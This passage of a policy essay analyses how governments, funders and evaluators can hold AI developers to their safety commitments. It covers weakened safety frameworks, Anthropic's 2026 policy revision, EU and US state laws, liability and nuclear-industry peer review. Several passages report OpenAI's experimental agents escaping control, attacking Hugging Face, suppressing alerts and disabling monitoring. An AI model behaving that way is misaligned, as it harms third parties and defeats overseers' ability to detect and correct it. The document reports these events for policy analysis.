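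An earlier California bill, SB 1047, is a harder case. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes, and the bill's author accepted several of them. One removed the state's power to sue a developer for careless safety practices before any catastrophe. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. If the original power would have led officials to punish guesswork, as Anthropic argued, its request to remove that power was honest persuasion. If that power was the only part of the bill that could have prevented a disaster, the request was an attempt at weak capture, even though the company was sincere and supported the result. Deciding between these with Carpenter and Moss's test requires a view on what the public needed.

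### Telling capture from agreement

An observer can seldom read a patron's motives, but can check its conduct over several years.

| What to look at | If the patron simply agrees with the client | If the client has captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | Some embarrass the client | None ever do |
| Drafts shown to the client | The client corrects facts and protects secrets | Conclusions soften or publication waits |
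| Standards | The patron wrote down in advance what would end its support, and keeps to it | The standard moves after each breach |
| The client's rivals | The same conduct earns the same criticism | Rivals get harsher treatment |
| The end of the tie | Its opinion stays much the same | Its opinion changes when the money, shares or access go |

The evidence in the last row is the most informative because it separates the patron's opinion from its dependence on the developer, but it usually comes too late to help. Written standards are more useful because anyone can check them while the relationship lasts. Open Philanthropy's 2017 questions were a good start, though they would have been stronger if they had named a result that would make the foundation leave.

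Favourable published findings don't by themselves show that an evaluator has been captured, since a well-behaved client may give it little to criticise. If an honest evaluator would find something embarrassing in one report out of four, a single favourable report is almost no evidence of capture. The chance of ten favourable reports in a row would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, which is reason to ask who approves the drafts.

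## How a partnership becomes hollow

A patron and a client can go on signing documents, holding meetings and exchanging audit reports long after any of it changes what the client does. Capture can produce a hollow partnership of this kind, but so can two honest parties who each take the easier option whenever one comes up. It usually happens in five steps:

1. The client makes a promise that would be costly to keep, such as holding back a product until it is safe.
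2. The client produces something easier to show, such as a policy document, a committee or a count of trained soldiers.
3. The patron accepts the substitute, because it needs progress to report.
4. The client quietly changes the promise to match what it is already doing.
5. Something tests the promise, and it fails.

More leverage doesn't prevent this. In an earlier example, a two-month delay for testing cost a company $500 million, and its expected loss from a breach was $320 million, so it broke the rule. Suppose the government triples the contract at stake, which raises the expected loss to $960 million. The company should now accept the delay. But if officials will take a report on its testing methods instead, and the report costs $5 million, the company will write the report instead of delaying for testing.

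### Decoupling and mimicry

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the plans, departments and procedures society expects of them because this brings money and legitimacy. These structures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school might check its teachers' certificates carefully but seldom check what its pupils have learned. Decoupled organisations tend to avoid close inspection and rely on good faith, since an inspector would find the gap between their formal structures and their work.

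The development economist Lant Pritchett and his co-authors Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews describe something similar in governments that receive aid. They call it isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. Predators avoid the scarlet king snake, for example, because its coloured bands resemble those of the venomous coral snake. A government can likewise set up an anti-corruption commission with the right name, law and organisation chart, and donors may treat it as if it worked. Pritchett and his co-authors put much of the blame on the donors. If donors give money based on appearances, an official who copies a foreign institution does better than one who tries something unfamiliar that might solve the problem.

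The difference matters to a patron because a decoupled client could do the work if forced to, while a mimic may not know how and won't learn from pressure alone.

### Afghanistan's army on paper

The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's army and police between 2002 and 2021. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress created in 2008, reported on the results every three months. On paper the forces had about 300,000 members, but commanders kept dead, absent or invented men on the rolls and pocketed their pay. In 2016 an official in Helmand, one of the most violent provinces, estimated that about 40 per cent of the forces there were "ghosts". When the Americans began counting personnel with a biometric payroll system in 2019, the reported total fell by tens of thousands.

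The patron also changed its own standard. American commanders originally called the top grade for Afghan units "independent". They renamed it "independent with advisors" and let units qualify with 75 per cent of their authorised staff and equipment, down from 85 per cent. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found that these changes explained part of the rise in top-rated units. In 2017 the American command classified much of the information on the Afghan forces' strength and performance that SIGAR had been publishing, and in 2019 it stopped estimating how many districts the government controlled.

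The real soldiers depended on American help that they could not replace. SIGAR found that Washington had modeled the Afghan forces on its own, which rely on air power and complicated supply systems. American aircraft did much of the bombing, and foreign contractors kept the Afghan air force flying. Early in 2021, American trainers judged that without the contractors, none of the air force's aircraft types would stay combat-effective for more than a few months. Washington withdrew the contractors along with its troops that summer. The Taliban took the first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August.

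SIGAR concluded in 2022 that the American decision to withdraw was the most important immediate cause of the Afghan army's collapse, which is one reason not to call the whole army a sham. Tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers and police also died in the war, and the special forces often fought well. But Washington could not learn from a grade of "independent with advisors" how a unit would perform without the advisers, which was what it most needed to know before leaving.

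### Responsible Care

Chemical companies knew how to pollute less, so their industry's safety code is a better example of decoupling. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and transporting chemicals safely. At first, members judged their own progress with no required outside checks, and the association had no explicit penalties for falling short.

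Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their toxic chemical releases whether or not they have joined any scheme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's releases from 1987 to 1996 with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

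Members differed from non-members in other ways, so the study can't prove that the programme slowed anyone down. But the dirtiest companies usually have the easiest cuts to make, and a working programme should have helped them catch up. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found that the members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution. In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification.

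King and Lenox could do this work because the government collected the same figures from everybody. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI developers, so outsiders mostly study what the companies write.

### OpenAI's fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, which would leave less for training and running products. Although the figure made the promise look easy to check, OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used.

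Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing unnamed people, reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never come close to giving it the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI could have answered that the four years had barely started, but the team that was supposed to receive the computers no longer existed, and the announcement had already helped OpenAI recruit.

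### What the safety frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" instead of firmly promising to pause.

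Some of these low scores reflect how new the field is. Aviation regulators have decades of accidents to learn from, while nobody yet has a mature method for estimating the risk of a model that hasn't been built. But newness doesn't excuse the eight of twelve companies that scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, a role banks have had for years.

A company that copied the best clause any rival had written on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that better frameworks are feasible, but a company could copy every clause without changing anything it does. Companies outside the leading five wrote the best clause on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because it is easy to make promises about very dangerous models when you aren't about to build one.

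Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they grade only what companies promise, and they warn that public grading may encourage promises made for show. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 of the United Arab Emirates write its framework, which ranked third. Their example of a broken promise is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document on its testing, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the threshold for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework, which had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

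### How the promises change

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. It counts changes to, for example, what a commitment covers, how firmly it binds the company or what follows from a test result. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

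That figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. When they are included, the weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 48 per cent of all changes. Companies kept adding new promises while they loosened old ones, which is consistent with substitution.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn what had changed from a company's own announcement or change log. For 64 per cent of the changes, they would not learn both which commitment had changed and in which direction, and for 30 per cent they would find nothing relevant. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version replaced this with "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to every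 twelve. In its change log, it said only that it was adjusting the schedule to match regulatory obligations, so it may have weakened a voluntary promise to match a legal minimum.

Announcements failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, since an organisation displaying a structure to outsiders will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. But if a vague mention counts as disclosure, the gap almost disappears, with 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings undisclosed. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe strengthenings more clearly. The coding also needs a second human reader, because Zhu checked it using versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the study.

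xAI gave no account of its changes at all. In June 2026 it dropped the MASK honesty threshold that it had declined to apply to its coding model, and replaced it with a general statement that it would judge whether risks were acceptable.

### Clauses about competitors

Some safety frameworks include terms under which the developer may relax them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that six of the thirteen companies with frameworks in October 2025 judged risk partly by comparison with what was already available, apparently including rivals' models. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, decide that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It must also stay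 more protective than the rival.

The reasoning is partly sound, because if a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, strict filters on a second model may achieve little. But a company can rarely see what safeguards a rival uses, and it has a commercial incentive to underestimate them. The terrorist may not know about the weaker model, or may get more help by using both. A second unsafe model also exposes more people to accidents.

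Williams and colleagues also worry that small increases in risk can compound. If six companies in turn each accept a risk 10 per cent above the one before, the last accepts a risk 77 per cent above the starting level, though each can truthfully say that it added only a little. They know of no parallel in aviation, where an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its rules because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

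The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. The grades are therefore the opinions of worried experts, but the finding about pause pledges is easier to verify because the texts are public. Meta's change log, for example, records that the company changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

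In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

Anthropic's revision is the most informative because its framework was the most demanding. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The table lists the main changes, and "ASL-3" is the company's name for the protections it already applies to its strongest models.

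| Subject | Before (version 2.2) | After (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training of any model comparable to one that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and while the lead lasts, or if every rival with such a model can show that it is safe |
| Last resort | Delete the weights of a model it cannot secure | No such promise |
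| Security against theft by states | A company commitment at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | First threshold at a model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher, followed by a full case that the risks are acceptable | One higher threshold, at a model that could squeeze two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The full case becomes a recommendation |
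| When to reassess | After a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future goals | Required protections, fixed in advance | A public Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

#### The pause

Anthropic's main reason is that stopping alone would put it at a competitive disadvantage and, it says, let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do regardless from what it thinks everyone should do.

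Gallagher accepts much of the diagnosis, writing that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and concludes that all developers need substantive standards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the problem is real but say that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. A Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk and justifies a release anyway would not have the same effect.

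The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to cross one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. It also replaced a general promise to pause with a promise to act promptly and use interim measures. Anthropic wrote in its change log that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Few people noticed these changes, which came sixteen months before the widely noticed loosening of 2026.

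#### Thresholds and future protections

Anthropic says that lists of required controls, drawn up years ahead, proved too rigid. Karnofsky adds that no one can currently meet the highest security standards. These are good reasons to drop a particular list, but weaker reasons to remove the lower of two warning thresholds for automated research, which left Anthropic with no commitment to act until AI progress had doubled. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want the company to restore the pause and replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

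#### The replacements

The Roadmap and the Risk Reports are easier to produce than a pause, so they could become substitutes that hollow out a promise. Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must commission a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the research threshold. Its annual outside audit covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

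The new documents still have some substance. Risk Reports cover important models that Anthropic uses only internally, which the public would otherwise hear little about, and most staff can read them unredacted. METR compared the public and private versions of the August report and showed that the public one was more reassuring. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred that it say so.

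Zhu's count qualifies that praise. Anthropic explained the end of the pause at length, but its announcement did not fully identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. For instance, it did not mention that the company had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger protection. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. Version 3.4, dated July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

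### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on making models more capable.

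Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its promise to do so. Version 3.0 would have required a delay only if the company were clearly ahead or its rivals were all demonstrably safe, and Amodei presented the decision as the company's own choice. A promise becomes hollow when the written commitment stays in place but the company gradually stops following it. Here the company acted more cautiously, at least for a while, even though its written commitment had become weaker.

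The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay's length. Such a small effect is plausible because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. On this estimate, the delay is a small sacrifice for Anthropic and gives the world almost no extra time.

But the delay was only partly meant to gain time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses that thieves or a misbehaving model could have exploited, the delay may be worth much more than three days. Outsiders can't yet tell, because that depends on what Anthropic finishes before January. The stop on general releases is more demanding because it costs sales and lasts until the filters improve, not until a set date.

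### Hollow or merely slow

Most reforms take longer than promised, and a patron that treats every delay as bad faith will drive away partners who are trying. The client's response to a missed goal helps distinguish delay from bad faith. A client that is only slow keeps the goal and reports that it is late. xAI was only slow when it published its framework six months after its own deadline, but when it removed the honesty threshold, it abolished the standard its models had trouble meeting. Anthropic has promised to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it, and to keep old Roadmaps online, which will let outsiders check whether its goals have changed.

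One missed goal is weak evidence that a company is hollow. If a slow but sincere company meets half its goals on time and a hollow one meets one in ten, a single miss is nearly twice as likely from the hollow company. Four misses in a row are about ten times as likely, with a probability of about 66 per cent for the hollow company and 6 per cent for the slow one. A patron should therefore ask for several dated goals a year instead of one distant one. OpenAI's four-year promise to its superalignment team gave outsiders no interim goals to count.

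A patron can also ask the developer for an example of a decision that the commitment changed. Anthropic has one from May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model had reached the threshold that required them. If a developer has released ten models under its framework and can't name one that the framework delayed, restricted or made more expensive, then probably either its thresholds are too high to matter or nobody consults them, though it may have been lucky with its models.

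Washington didn't settle what its client in Afghanistan could do without help. It could have withdrawn contractors from one squadron for a few months and counted the aircraft that still flew. An auditor could run a similar test on an AI developer by planting a harmless fake breach in its logs, without telling the safety team, to see whether its monitors find the breach and whether anyone then holds up a release. A slow company might fail the first time and do better the next. If it fails again in the same way after promising to fix the problem, the patron has learned something it wouldn't have learned from any framework or Risk Report.

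## Where the comparison fails and what could replace dependence

The United States could stop paying Diem's army, but it could not pass a law in Saigon, send inspectors into his ministries against his will or take his generals to court. Much of the wartime evidence on leverage reflects these limits, which a government doesn't face when it deals with a company on its own territory. AI developers also differ from besieged rulers because they have rivals, gain power as their product improves, and produce the danger they are supposed to contain.

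### A patron that makes the law

In the decision rule q × r × L > c, a patron at war can rarely make L, the client's loss from punishment, larger than the support it gives. A government dealing with an AI company can also fine it, demand its records, sue it or forbid a product, so L can include things the government never provided. Punishment is also less risky for the government. Washington hesitated to cut Diem's aid because his collapse would have been a defeat for the United States, whereas a company that pays a large fine usually stays in business. The wartime record therefore probably underestimates how much governments can influence AI companies. It is a better guide to what funders, evaluators and advocates can expect, since they have little to withhold except their support.

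AI developers can use courts and elections to limit a government patron in ways that Diem could not. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won much of its case in California, and developers spend money on legislative campaigns. A government's authority also weakens at its border. The European Union can set terms for selling AI models to Europeans, but a company can sell them elsewhere instead. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

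### Clients that compete

Competition between developers mostly helps a government that wants fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did, but it also gives people a motive to report on a client. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals evaluate their models before release.

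A rival has the skill to find faults and a reason to look hard, so the scheme could raise q, the chance that somebody notices a breach. It could also produce exaggerated findings, or lenient ones from companies hoping for the same treatment in return. Few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model. A government could still use rivals as a source of complaints if its own staff could check them.

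### Clients that outgrow their patrons

Success makes both a wartime client and an AI developer less dependent on outside support. By the time the client succeeds, the rebels have lost and the patron can go home. But a successful developer's product becomes more capable and possibly more dangerous, so restraint starts to matter more just as the company needs that support less.

Suppose a government contract is worth $1 billion to a developer, and a breach has a 0.32 chance of being detected and punished, so the expected loss from a breach is $320 million. The developer has promised a safety delay that costs 5 per cent of its annual revenue, which starts at $2 billion and triples every year. The delay costs $100 million in the first year, $300 million in the second and $900 million in the third. The developer keeps its promise for two years and then breaks it, although the contract is the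 same and nobody has changed their mind about safety.

A patron should therefore bargain early and set penalties as a share of revenue, so that they grow with the cost of complying. Growth does expose a company to some new pressures. A listed company must disclose its risks to investors, and Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A large company also has more assets for a court to take.

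### Clients that make the danger

Rulers such as Diem often strengthened the rebellions they were fighting, but the rebels existed independently of them, so the guerrillas would have gained if Washington had shut down Diem's government. When a government stops a developer's risky experiment, however, it removes the danger from that experiment.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case so far, because the attackers were OpenAI's own experimental agents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

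This weakens the client's reverse leverage. A patron at war harms itself when it halts its client's work, but halting an AI developer can be part of the remedy. The developer's best reply is that a rival will build the same thing anyway. That argument is weaker the further behind the rival is, and it fails if the same rule binds the rival, at least within one country. Hugging Face was also not a party to any bargain between OpenAI and a patron. Conditions on support are an odd way to protect third parties whom a company's work can injure, and most industries rely on law instead.

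### Binding law

A law lets the government set L in advance. It also applies to every developer at once, so complying puts a developer at less of a competitive disadvantage. The table shows the main laws on frontier models as of early December 2026.

| Law | In force? | Who can check or enforce | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes. Fines became possible on 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, which can demand access to a model and test it | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
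| California, Senate Bill 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The state attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European law is by far the strongest. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

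Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue early in 2026, and a fine of 3 per cent of that would be $600 million. With the earlier chances of 0.8 for detection and 0.4 for action, the expected loss is $192 million. A company facing that loss would pay for $100 million of testing but would not accept a delay costing $350 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. If Europe supplied a fifth of revenue, or $4 billion, a 9 per cent chance of losing it would outweigh the cost of the delay.

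The Commission has yet to show how willing it is to use these powers against a large American developer. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, so European officials deciding whether to fine one also have to consider the risk of tariffs. Under the code, developers also write their own frameworks and propose what level of risk is acceptable, though the Commission can now judge both.

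American states have not gone as far. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. New York will allow only 72 hours. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder law. Illinois has also enacted a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, officials can punish a developer for breaking its own published policy but can't stop a release.

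#### Who overrides whom

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one, which lawyers call preemption. A 2025 attempt to block state rules without putting much in their place failed because of Republican opposition, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law.

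Later proposals offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden them for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents under one national standard (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports it. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington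 block unsafe models*, 2026).

Whether this is a good trade depends on who would enforce the new law. Suppose the federal government has a 0.1 chance of acting on a breach, and each of three states has a 0.2 chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 0.54. A national law that removes the states cuts this chance, r, to 0.1. To keep developers' expected loss the same, Congress would have to make the penalty more than five times as large or persuade the federal government to act much more often. States copy one another, so the true gap is probably smaller. But an administration that has promised not to limit AI development is a poor choice as the only enforcer.

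None of these proposals had become law by early December. On 29 September, the day Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill for mandatory safety reviews by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz objected, and one objection is enough to block a bill under that procedure, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). His objection therefore doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Separate talks between the parties had also stalled by then, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November election.

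### Liability

A court can make a company pay for harm even if no legislature foresaw how the harm would happen, so the threat of a lawsuit covers conduct that statutes leave out. A lawsuit also gives the state power to demand documents, which raises q.

California's case against OpenAI, which Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, rests on two laws much older than frontier AI. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a "public nuisance", meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet tested these allegations.

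*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The reply has some force, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. But if the problem is common to the industry, the case for industry-wide rules is stronger, and OpenAI's duty to the people its agents attacked is no smaller.

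The size of any penalty is hard to estimate. California can claim $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and it is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts sometimes count differently. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order changes in how it works, which could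 cost the company more than any fine.

The suit could make developers less open. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's publications, including its disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that published nothing would have given him less to quote. But he also treats secrecy as part of the offence, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If courts penalise secrecy more heavily than the incidents, companies will have reason to keep disclosing.

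Liability works badly for the worst cases. Someone has to be harmed first, and a plaintiff has to trace the harm to one company's decision. The largest accidents could also cost more than the company could pay. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

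### The state's own testers

The United States relied on Diem's officials to count the hamlets, and a government without its own experts relies on AI developers in a similar way. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers are public employees, so they don't need a developer's money, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack. By December 2025 they had tested more than 30 frontier models. They reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. They also reported that one recent model took about 40 times as much expert effort to get past as another released six months earlier, an improvement few outsiders could have measured.

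The institute depends on companies for access to models before release, and no British law gives it the power to delay a release. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it postponed the bill once in government. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements.

State testing mainly raises q, which is of little use while r stays low. The Belfer Center study, in which most adverse findings drew no documented company response, covered government institutes as well as private evaluators. It compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended copying those industries' formal procedures for how inspectors get access, how a company must respond, who confirms that it has fixed the problem and who follows up.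 Britain has the inspectors but lacks these procedures. The European Commission has the legal powers but needs more people with the British institute's skills, so each could learn from the other.

A state laboratory also needs access to models in development, since a test before public release would have missed the Hugging Face attack. A government is often a customer as well as an inspector, and officials who rely on a model for defence work may be slower to publish its faults.

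### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create one. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and checks whether they follow them. It works because the law requires most brokers to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public. If AI developers could leave their own body without penalty, it would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, than FINRA.

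Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

#### What made nuclear peer review work

American nuclear power is the best-known example of an industry that policed itself with some success. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other nuclear companies also suffered, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for a time and the public turned against the technology. Under a federal insurance law, every reactor owner could also have to help pay for an accident at another company's plant. That year, the electricity companies created the Institute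 of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO sent teams that included engineers from other companies to inspect each plant every year or two. It graded the plants and showed the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting, so a careless executive had to face colleagues who might suffer for his mistakes. The industry's insurer came to use the grades in setting premiums.

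INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. Early in 1988, with the plant still shut, INPO sent the company's directors a damning report, and the president and the chairman both soon left. INPO's criticism became effective once the regulator had shown that it could close the plant.

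The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO can't take all the credit. And in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Inspectors from both INPO and the regulator had missed the damage.

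#### Whether AI developers are hostages of each other

AI developers have part of what made INPO work. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the alarm spread to the whole industry, and six companies signed an accord within three months. But AI developers compete with each other, and one can gain from a rival's disaster. Electricity companies mostly had local monopolies, so they could share operating secrets without losing customers to each other, and regulators often let them recover the cost of safety through electricity prices.

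Suppose a serious accident at one careless developer would lead to a freeze that costs each of five others $5 billion, and that pressure from those five would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 4 to 2 per cent. Each of the five would gain 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million a year, from applying that pressure. The gain would vanish if the accident also sent each of them customers worth $6 billion. Peer review can work only while a developer expects to lose more from a rival's accident than it would win in new business.

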